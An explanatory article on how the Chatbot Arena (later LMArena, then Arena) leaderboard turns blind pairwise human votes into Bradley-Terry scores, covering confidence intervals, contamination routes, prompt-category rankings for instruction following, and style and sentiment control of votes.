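# Comparing language models by pairwise human votes, and the contamination of arena data

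## How an arena turns votes into a ranking

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write an answer to a prompt, which is whatever a person types. Companies release new models almost weekly, and their customers need a way to tell which one is better. The traditional tool is the benchmark, a fixed list of questions with an answer key. Benchmarks work well for arithmetic and multiple choice but poorly for a request like writing a wedding speech, which has no answer key.

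An arena shows a person two answers to the same prompt, hides the names of the models that wrote them, and records which answer the person prefers. It computes a ranking from many such votes.

Arena, the best known platform of this kind, began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, within a research collective called LMSYS. It opened in spring 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), contains a first table of nine models and about 4,700 votes. The platform moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By mid-2026 the platform had more than 10 million visitors a month and had collected over 82 million votes, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*.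 That total includes separate arenas for images, video, web search and code. The text table alone, as Arena (2026) published it on 22 November, ranks 427 models using 9,241,799 votes.

### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A person types a prompt, for instance a question about a clause in a lease, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, as A and B. In the design described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the voter then has four buttons: A is better, B is better, "tie" and "both are bad". A vote for A or B is a decisive vote. A voter who cannot choose yet can keep chatting with both models until one seems better. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the site reveals the names only after the vote and draws two new models for the next prompt.

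Chiang and colleagues chose this format because each voter can say which of two answers is better, whereas thousands of strangers would not all agree on what seven out of ten means. The site also doesn't suggest prompts, so that people bring their own.

Anonymity matters because a voter who knows the models' names may vote for the brand. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from the mode in which users choose the two models. An answer can still reveal which model wrote it by naming the model's maker, so the founding team filtered out conversations containing words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic".

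Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting the votes from them, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

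The arena also weights its choice of models. The founding team favoured pairs of similar strength, where the outcome was least certain, and later tested a rule that picks the pair for which one more vote would be most informative. In a simulation based on past votes, 4,400 votes under that rule estimated the win rates between pairs as precisely as 6,800 votes on random pairs. For the models' overall scores, the rule needed only slightly fewer votes than random selection, 16,400 against 17,200. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena samples public models roughly evenly but gives new and leading ones extra battles. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the table.

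### Why a count of wins will not do

Ranking models by the share of battles they win ignores the strength of their opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In the founding paper's data, GPT-4-Turbo, the leader at the time, won 68% of its 2,564 battles with GPT-4-0613, an older model from the same company, and 90% of its 144 battles with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Had the site paired it with Mistral-7B-Instruct more often, GPT-4-Turbo's overall win rate would have risen without the model being any better.

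The ranking method must give more credit for beating a strong language model than for beating a weak one, even though every model's strength is unknown. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method published in 1952, does this by estimating all the strengths at once.

### From votes to scores

The model gives each competitor one number. If A has the score a and B has the score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

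Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, and the analyst has to fix one model's score at an arbitrary value. The formula is easier to handle as odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The odds that A beats B are e^(a − b), so multiplying them by the odds that B beats C gives the odds that A beats C.

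Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and B beats C in 60%. Each of these is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The ranking model multiplies them to get the odds of A against C, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. It therefore predicts that A would win 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%, of votes against C, even if no one has compared the two directly.

The Bradley-Terry model can be checked against real votes. In the founding paper, GPT-4-Turbo beat GPT-4-0613 in 68% of battles, and GPT-4-0613 beat Mistral-7B-Instruct in 80%. Multiplying the odds predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Mistral-7B-Instruct in 89% of battles, and it won 90%. Other chains of results fit worse. Mixtral-8x7B beat Llama-2-70B in 58% of battles, and Llama-2-70B beat Llama-2-13B in 61%, which predicts a 68% win rate for Mixtral-8x7B against Llama-2-13B. The actual rate was only 53%, but it came from just 66 battles, so luck may explain much of the gap, though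 perhaps not all.

Arena finds the scores with a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the set-up. Each battle becomes one row of data, with a column for every model. The row holds +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost.

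For any trial set of scores, the formula gives a probability p that the left model wins a given battle. The regression assigns a penalty of −log p if the left model won and −log(1 − p) if it did not. A 90% prediction gets a penalty of about 0.1 if it is right and 2.3 if it is wrong. The computer adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty over all battles, and the resulting scores are the estimates.

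Because the site draws some pairs more often than others, Chiang and colleagues divide each battle's penalty by the probability of drawing that pair, which keeps frequently drawn pairs from dominating the result. The regression can also include extra variables. Arena uses these to correct for which answer appears on the left, for which company was behind the earlier chat, and, in style control, for differences in length and formatting.

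The basic formula covers only wins and losses, so LMSYS chose to count a tie as half a win and half a loss. An expected win rate of 60% could therefore mean 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses in 100 votes. When a voter chooses "both are bad", a single scale of relative strength cannot record that neither answer was useful.

### From scores to points

The scores that come out of the regression are small numbers, mostly between 0 and 3 in the founding paper. Arena publishes them on the scale that chess players know from the Elo rating. *Elo* is the name of the scale's inventor, and *Arena score* is the platform's present term for what it used to call the Elo score. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), a comparison of rating systems, prints the chess formula, which has base 10 and a divisor of 400:

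P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, where each rating is the regression's score multiplied by about 174, plus a constant. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, a 400-point lead 91%, and a 10-point lead 51.4%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a score of 1,500 can't be interpreted without another score to compare it with.

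In its first months, Chatbot Arena used the chess rating method as well as the chess scale. After each battle, it adjusted both models' ratings in proportion to the gap between the result and the forecast. This method gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. For language models, it made the ratings unstable and dependent on the order of the votes, so LMSYS had to shuffle the data a thousand times and average the results. In December 2023, LMSYS switched to a single fit to all the votes. Its *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a later post with the same main title as the launch announcement, explains that this makes better use of the data because the platform holds the full history of votes and most models do not change once released.

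Not everyone agrees that Bradley-Terry is the best choice. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on researchers who fitted several rating systems to part of two vote collections and tested them on the rest. Glicko, a relative of Elo common in e-sports, gave the most consistent rankings. Bradley-Terry could match Glicko's accuracy only when all models had similar numbers of comparisons. Those numbers vary widely on Arena, though LMArena has since added a reweighting step for models with few battles.

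### Reading a real table

Every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and a different batch of voters would have produced a slightly different one. Arena therefore gives each score a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that it contains the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. LMSYS first obtained these intervals by bootstrap, which meant drawing a new data set at random from the old votes, refitting the scores, and repeating this many times to see how much the scores varied. The current code uses a faster, direct formula. Chiang and colleagues preferred a version called the "sandwich" estimate, which stays valid even where the Bradley-Terry formula does not quite describe the voters. In that case, the interval measures the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores but not how badly they fit.

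IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology news site, reproduces the top of Arena's text table for the week ending 6 September 2026. The last two columns below are calculated from the scores. The words in brackets after a model's name are settings for how long it reasons before answering.

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Range | Leader's expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
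| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ±5 | 27,189 | 1502–1512 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505 ±4 | 72,099 | 1501–1509 | 50.3% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504 ±11 | 2,906 | 1493–1515 | 50.4% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1502 ±4 | 60,103 | 1498–1506 | 50.7% |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 ±10 | 3,240 | 1489–1509 | 51.2% |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ±3 | 76,015 | 1495–1501 | 51.3% |
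| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ±4 | 61,238 | 1490–1498 | 51.9% |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1494 ±9 | 5,125 | 1485–1503 | 51.9% |

First and eighth place are 13 points apart. If the two models met in 100 battles, the higher-ranked one should win about 52. A user who switched from one to the other would probably not notice a difference.

Arena also publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which gives the best and worst places it could hold given the score ranges. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own. Gemini 3.8 Flash is in eighth place, but its range goes up to 1503 and no model's range begins higher than that, so its best possible place is first. Claude Opus 4.7 has the same score but twelve times as many votes, which narrow its range. That range ends at 1498, below the whole range of at least one other model, so the model's best possible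 place is below first.

The overlap rule is cautious, because two ranges can overlap even when the difference between the scores is probably real. If the errors in the first and eighth scores are independent, the margin on the 13-point gap is about ±10, so the leader is most likely ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, though by very little.

The ranges become very wide when there are few votes. In the December table for French prompts from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the first-place model had 377 votes, a score of 1518 ±33 and a rank spread from 1 to 23.

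Arena's own table of 22 November 2026 is newer but shows no intervals. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the runner-up and 25 ahead of eighth place, so it should win 51% of the time against the runner-up and 54% against the eighth-place model. It should win 78% of the time against Granite 4.1 8B, a small and cheap model with 1,305 points. Between September and November, Claude Opus 4.6 (High) fell from second place to seventh because stronger models joined the table, while its own score moved by only two points.

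### What the scores take for granted

This kind of ranking assumes that a single number per model is enough to describe voters' choices. It also depends on other conditions that the votes cannot guarantee.

Chains of battles must connect all the models. If one group of models only ever met its own members, the regression could rank them among themselves but not against the rest. It is also a problem if only a few battles link two groups, because comparisons between the groups then depend on those few votes. This is one reason it matters which models Arena retires, meaning that it stops showing them in battles but keeps their old scores.

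The regression also requires stable conditions. It treats votes from 2023 and 2026 as evidence about the same quantity, so the model behind a name must not change. LMSYS faced this problem in 2023 with two versions of GPT-4. The March version scored 1201 and its June replacement 1152, but the March version had left the arena in the summer and had never faced the newer models. Voters may have preferred it, or the voters and their prompts may have changed. LMSYS returned it to the arena to find out, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

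A model's overall score also depends on the mix of prompts, because it is an average over whatever people type. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with a language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. The mix changed in May 2026, when Arena added votes with longer and harder prompts and more coding.

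Finally, the published results must not be selected from a larger set. Arena's policy allows providers (the companies and groups that submit models) to test several unreleased variants under code names and see the scores privately. Because scores depend partly on luck, if a provider tests ten equally good variants and releases the one that scored highest, its test score will on average be too high. Arena marks such a score as "preliminary" until it has collected enough votes after the release.

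### How the founders checked the votes

None of this helps if the votes are careless. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues gave experts, who were Berkeley graduate students, 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

Arena's voters agreed with individual experts in 73% to 83% of cases. The experts agreed with each other in 90% of the Llama battles and 79% of the GPT-3.5 battles. When experts disagreed, the prompt usually had no single right answer. The authors attribute most of the remaining gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

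Those errors made Llama-2-13B look closer to GPT-4-Turbo than it was, because careless votes pull every result towards 50%. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the battles between the two models, while the two experts gave it 89% and 87%. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 250 points according to the voters and 330 to 370 according to the experts.

The authors concluded that the votes were of decent quality, which is fair for 2024, but both pairings were lopsided. Agreement about a model that wins four battles in five is weak evidence about the ranking of today's top models, where the expected margin is one or two wins in a hundred and a small bias shared by voters could decide the order. The authors also expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

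They also built a test for bad voters that compares each user's votes with the usual results for the same pairs. They tried it on 25 users who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered gibberish, and on 25 normal users. A strict setting caught 13 of the bad voters and wrongly flagged one normal user. A looser one caught 21 and wrongly flagged eight. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with anomalous patterns.

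### Four routes of contamination

Chiang and colleagues gave contamination as one reason for building an arena, because the questions in a fixed test set leak into training data, whereas a prompt someone has just thought of should be new to every model. The reasoning is sound, but arena data can be contaminated too. Contamination, in the broad sense, is any overlap or intrusion that makes a score reflect something other than how well a model answers new prompts, and it can happen in four ways.

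- People type published benchmark questions into the arena as prompts, and a model that met those questions in training can win the vote from memory.
- Providers train on arena prompts, some of which Arena shares with them or releases in public datasets, and their models then face prompts much like the ones they practised on.
- Researchers publish arena prompts as fixed test sets, such as the 500 difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, and these can end up in training data like any other benchmark.
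- Some voters click without a real preference, out of boredom or to push a favourite model, and any such vote that gets past the filters counts as much as a careful one.

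## What arena votes show about following instructions

Following instructions means doing what the prompt asks, including keeping to any explicit limit on length, format or number. Someone who wants advice on cycling in winter might ask for three bullet points and fewer than 50 words. An answer can give excellent advice and still break both limits. The research institute Ai2 (2026), which builds tests of this skill, gives similar examples, such as a summary in three sentences or an answer that must include one word and avoid another.

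Arena publishes a separate ranking for prompts of this kind. A large release of votes from 2025 helps to explain what that ranking measures.

### What people asked

In July 2025 the platform, then called LMArena, released about 140,000 conversations from its text arena. Each record includes the vote, both answers and the prompt's category tags. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the post published with the data, covers votes from 17 April to 25 July. People wrote in more than 100 languages, and just over half of the prompts were in English.

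| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| Multi-turn (more than one message) | 17.8% |
| Long query | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Math | 6.9% |

The shares add up to 134% because one prompt can carry several tags.

On 27 May, midway through this period, LMArena launched a new interface that let people continue the conversation after voting. Both of the next two models then receive the winning answer as context for the follow-up prompt. After a tie or a vote of "both are bad", each new model gets the earlier answer from its own side of the screen. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes. The shares in the table count only first votes on the new interface, so that one busy user can't dominate them.

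All the Gemini models won less often in follow-up votes than in first votes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate fell much less when the earlier winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. A follow-up such as "now make it shorter" partly tests how well a model continues another model's text, which is a different skill from answering a new prompt.

LMArena also compared the mix of prompts before and after 17 April. The shares of hard prompts and coding had grown, while those of instruction following, math and creative writing had shrunk. The fall in instruction following was mostly due to a change LMArena had made to the program that assigns the tags, rather than to a change in what users asked.

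### How a prompt gets its tags

A language model reads each prompt and tags it with the categories it belongs to. Llama 3 70B used to do this job, but LMArena replaced it with DeepSeek V3 after testing both on a small set of prompts. In that test, a prompt counted as instruction following if at least two of four larger language models labeled it that way, so the test measures agreement with other models, not with people.

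According to the key, only 57% of the old tagger's instruction-following labels were correct, compared with 89% of the new tagger's. But the new tagger found just 70% of the instruction-following prompts in the key, while the old one found 89%. These figures imply that the new tagger applies the label about half as often as the old one on the same data.

By the same calculation, the change of tagger alone accounts for an increase of about 20% in hard prompts, so part of their apparent growth may not be real either. The two taggers label equally many prompts as creative writing, which suggests that people did ask for less of it.

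Hard prompts need more than one decision. In 2024 LMSYS listed seven properties of a demanding prompt, and the tagger checks each of them:

- specificity: the prompt asks for a definite output
- domain knowledge: a good answer needs expertise in a field
- complexity: the task has several steps or parts
- problem-solving: the model has to reason its way to a solution
- creativity: the task calls for an original approach
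- technical accuracy: the answer must be technically correct
- real-world application: the task has a practical use.

A prompt counts as hard if it has at least six of the seven properties. The request for cycling advice is specific and practical but needs little expertise or reasoning, so it would probably count as instruction following but not as hard. LMSYS first used the properties in April 2024 to choose the prompts for Arena-Hard, and built the hard-prompt category on them in May.

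### Ranks within a category

Arena ranks models on instruction following by refitting the Bradley-Terry model using only the battles whose prompts are tagged as instruction following. Voting works the same way in these battles as in any other. Voters don't know how a prompt is tagged, and Arena doesn't ask them whether an answer followed the prompt.

A category ranking uses fewer votes than the overall ranking. According to Arena, the ranking for software and IT prompts used 3,086,586 votes on 22 November 2026, a third of the overall total. Gemini 4 Carbon led that ranking by one point and the overall ranking by seven. The margin of error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of votes. If a category holds 21% of a model's votes, as instruction following did in the 2025 data, a margin of ±5 points becomes about ±11. Instruction following's share has probably grown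 since then, because the direct-chat battles that Arena began counting in May 2026 lean towards it.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed places in each category side by side in October 2025. These are some of them.

| Model | Overall | Hard prompts | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
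| GPT-5 (high) | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| o3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 (July version) | 11 | 14 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 29 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 30 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 41 | 30 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66 | 69 | 77 |

Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and by November 2026 Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking stood 86th overall. The best of the older models did well in every column, and the larger differences appeared just below them. Anthropic's Claude models placed higher on instruction following than overall, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 placed lower.

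Some of the movement in rank comes from how LMArena handled ties. Models shared a rank when their score ranges overlapped, and the wider ranges in a category produce more overlaps, which tends to improve every model's rank. This may partly explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise from 41st to 10th, but not Kimi K2's drop from 11th to 37th.

Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, found that such categories, when broad, are of little use to someone choosing among the leading models. Prompt routing means sending each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well. Their method learns a separate set of Bradley-Terry scores for each category from a limited number of votes. At every step it takes a prompt, chooses a pair of models according to how uncertain the comparison still is, looks up a recorded vote on that pair and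 updates the scores.

They ran the method on the five models with the most comparisons in the 140,000-conversation release, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, which left 3,325 votes. After 300 steps, the category scores predicted votes hardly better than a coin toss, and choosing pairs by uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. The same method had approached 80% accuracy on MT-Bench, an older set of 80 questions answered by six models of very unequal strength.

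Roy and colleagues suggest that the best models have become too similar for broad categories to separate them. This is plausible, though the test was hard to pass. They sorted the prompts with a simple classifier trained on MT-Bench questions instead of using LMArena's own tags. MT-Bench's eight categories are subjects such as writing, coding and humanities, and don't include instruction following. Three hundred votes are also few for learning five models' scores in eight categories. If the better of two models wins only 52 battles in 100, even someone who knew the true ranking would predict only 52% of votes correctly.

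Prompt categories mattered more when the models differed more. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) reports that in spring 2024, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat other top models on open-ended writing but lost to them on math and coding, and that its win rate fell significantly as prompts became harder.

### Tests that a program can mark

A short computer program can check whether an answer kept to a word limit, which a vote does not record. IFEval, a 2023 test, has 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a list of words to include. Leading models now score close to 100% on it.

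In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found that most models had overfitted to the small set of constraints in existing tests and performed poorly on unfamiliar ones. They built a test, IFBench, with 58 further types of constraint.

In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by spreading IFBench constraints over a conversation. The user writes four to ten messages containing one to three constraints in total, and the model's final answer has to satisfy all of them. The researchers kept only tasks that a strong model had solved in at least one of eight attempts, so every task is possible.

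Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 14 models, passing 48.4% of the tasks against an average of 25.1%. Models struggled mainly with meeting several constraints at once. With three constraints, most passed about a third as often as with one. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference, so forgetting early instructions was not the main problem.

The second part of ComplexIF tests instructions that a program can't check, such as keeping a certain tone. Three language models judge most of these. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in this part, but it had also written the tasks, solved them in the selection stage and served as one of the three judges, so its lead should be treated with some caution.

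The newest large models generally do well in both Arena votes and these tests. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in Arena's overall table of November 2026 and scored 70.9% on a test of professional instructions published by the data company Surge AI. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page ranks it third, behind two other Gemini 4 models.

Individual models often rank in a different order, however. GPT-6 Astra scored 70.8% on the Surge AI test, almost the same as Gemini 4 Carbon, but it is not in Arena's top fifteen. Its Arena score must therefore be at least 34 points below Gemini 4 Carbon's, so voters should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon in about 55% or more of battles between the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but it is also outside Arena's top fifteen, where Claude Opus 4.6 is seventh.

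Those comparisons use overall rankings, but the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 can be compared more closely, within the instruction-following category. In October 2025, voters put the version that reasons before answering in 8th place in that category and the ordinary version in 22nd. But the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), which used 57 prompts with program-checked constraints, found that the reasoning version forgot instructions slightly more often. Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In ComplexIF, it raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%.

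### When the longer answer wins

The cycling prompt shows how this can happen. Suppose the first model answers:

- Fit wider tyres and lower the pressure slightly for grip.
- Clean and oil the chain weekly, because road salt rusts it.
- Mount bright front and rear lights, and charge them every night.

The first model's answer has three bullet points and 32 words. The second model's answer has six bullet points and 140 words under bold headings, and includes tyre pressures, a suitable chain oil and a tip about mudguards. A program that counts bullets and words would pass the first answer and fail the second.

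A voter might still choose the second. The voter may have meant the 50-word limit only as a guess at how much there was to say, or may have forgotten it while reading the answer. Length and formatting also attract votes in their own right. If voters chose the second model in 60 of 100 such battles, it would lead the instruction-following ranking by 70 points even though it never complied with the instructions.

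The program doesn't measure quality, so it would pass three bullet points of nonsense and fail an excellent answer of 51 words. The voter's choice may be more useful to someone who set the limit casually, but someone who has to fit the text into a form needs the program's verdict.

Even if voters always favored the answer that followed instructions, we could not tell from their votes how often a model complies. Suppose one model complies in 90% of its answers and another in 80%, independently of each other. Only the first complies in 18% of battles, and only the second in 8%. In the remaining 74%, both comply or both fail, so voters choose on other grounds. If those votes split evenly, the first model wins 18 + 37 = 55% of battles, which is a lead of about 35 points on the Elo scale.

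If the models comply in only 20% and 10% of their answers, the first alone complies in 18% of battles and the second alone in 8%, as before, so the lead is again 35 points. The ranking therefore can't show whether the two models are fairly reliable or very unreliable.

A model's rank in an arena category reflects how much voters prefer its answers on a certain kind of prompt, not how often it follows instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared first place in the instruction-following category in October 2025 but failed more than half of the program-checked tasks in ComplexIF. A business that needs answers of a fixed length should test for that directly.

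### The reasons voters give

Arena's votes don't come with reasons, but a smaller platform has collected some. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena for data-science reports. A user uploads a data set and a task, and two models each produce a complete analysis, with charts, tables and conclusions. The user chooses one of the two models, but the site hides which model wrote which report until after the vote. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

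Voters could tick one or more reasons for their choice, and did so in 1,751 comparisons. "More complete" appeared in 60.9% of these, "More accurate" in 48.5% and "Better charts" in 31.8%. "Faster" was the least common named reason, at 11.1%. The list had no option for following instructions, so a voter who cared about that had to choose "Other" or count it under one of the named reasons.

Which model led depended on the reason voters gave for their choice. Claude Opus 5 was first overall, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also led when voters cited completeness or charts. GPT-5.6 Sol led when voters cited accuracy, but this reflects voters' impressions, since no one checked the reports against known answers.

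Sun and colleagues then showed 500 of the pairs to three language models, which agreed with the human vote about two-thirds of the time. People chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, while the models did so 57% of the time. In one pair of survival analyses, which estimate the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown, the voter preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three models chose the other. Two of them explained that the report they chose dealt properly with cases in which the event had not yet happened, and that it did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

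In 37 pairs, the three models agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while the models chose it in 68% to 78%. With so few pairs, the human rate could easily have been anywhere from about 26% to 56%. The same three models also judged which report was more correct, which gives them an advantage in the comparison. The voters may have preferred good charts to correct statistics, or they may not have noticed the errors.

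## Measuring the effect of length, formatting and tone

Voters on the data-science arena often chose the report with more charts, and in the cycling example a longer answer could win despite breaking the limits in the prompt. In August 2024 LMSYS set out to measure how much presentation affects votes across all of Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than expected from their reputation. LMSYS suspected that presentation partly explained both results.

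LMSYS used a method it called style control, which counted four features of every answer. These were its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its markdown headers, lists and bold passages. Markdown is a notation that marks formatting in plain text, for instance with two asterisks on either side of a bold phrase.

### Style terms in the regression

The ordinary Bradley-Terry regression explains each vote by the two models' scores, a and b. Style control adds one term for each feature:

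log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each z measures how far answer A exceeds answer B on one feature in that battle, and each γ (gamma) is a coefficient for how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The regression estimates the coefficients and the model scores together. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the length coefficient is positive, and the regression attributes some of those wins to length instead of to the models. Arena says it uses Bradley-Terry partly because such terms are easy to add.

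LMSYS calculates each z in two steps. The first divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

relative difference = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Here f_A and f_B are the two answers' values for one feature, such as their lengths in tokens. The result always lies between −1 and 1. LMSYS chose this scaling because a given gap matters more between short answers than between long ones. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens have a relative difference of 20 / 1,020, or 0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens are also 20 apart, but their relative difference is 20 / 60, or 0.33. The length correction in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, starts from the raw difference, so it would treat the two pairs alike.

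The scaling suits length better than formatting. One header against none gives a relative difference of 1, and so do twenty headers against none.

The second step puts the four features on a common scale. LMSYS calls this step only "normalize", but *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which later tested the method on French votes, describes it as standardizing. One unit of z is therefore one standard deviation, which measures how widely the relative difference varies from battle to battle, rather than a fixed number of tokens. LMSYS's post doesn't give that standard deviation. If it were 0.3, an answer of 650 tokens and one of 350 would differ by one unit.

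### The size of the effects

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, then with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When length, lists, headers and bold are all included, a lead of one standard deviation in length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. Between two otherwise equal models, the longer answer should win 1.28 / 2.28, or 56%, of the time. On Arena's scale, that advantage is 0.249 × 174, or about 43 points, more than three times the gap between first and eighth place in September 2026. The same lead in lists adds about 5 points, compared with 4 for headers and 3 for bold.

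The formatting coefficients are much larger when the regression omits length. Long answers usually contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists also includes some of the effect of length. Adding length lowers the list coefficient from 0.111 to 0.031, while adding formatting lowers the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249.

A model's controlled score depends on these coefficients and on the typical style of its answers. Suppose one model wins 60% of its battles with another, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes about 43 of those points to length. The remaining lead of 27 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of 54% if both models wrote answers of the same length.

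### How the ranking changed

The next table shows some of the models that LMSYS ranked with and without style control. Four of them shared sixth place before any control.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
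| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The changes were consistent with the suspicion that prompted the work. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. Many models in the middle of the table had nearly equal scores, so a modest change in score could move a model many places.

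Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length has a much larger coefficient. It probably used fewer lists and headers than other models but wrote answers of fairly ordinary length.

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to tie with ChatGPT-4o for 1st, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. LMSYS also said Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in LMSYS's tables it rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts and did not move overall.

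### Adding tone

By spring 2025 many new models had become more cheerful. In April, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression, under the name sentiment control. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, assigned the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive". It was instructed to judge only how the chatbot expressed itself, ignoring the user's messages and the subject. An enthusiastic answer counted as very positive, a calm and factual one as neutral, and a strongly dismissive or sarcastic one as very negative.

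LMArena then calculated how often answers in one tone beat answers in another. Each row below gives the win rate of the tone on the left.

| Tone | Against very negative | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
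| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except negative, and Arena suggests voters may find neutral answers disengaged, especially on creative or open-ended tasks.

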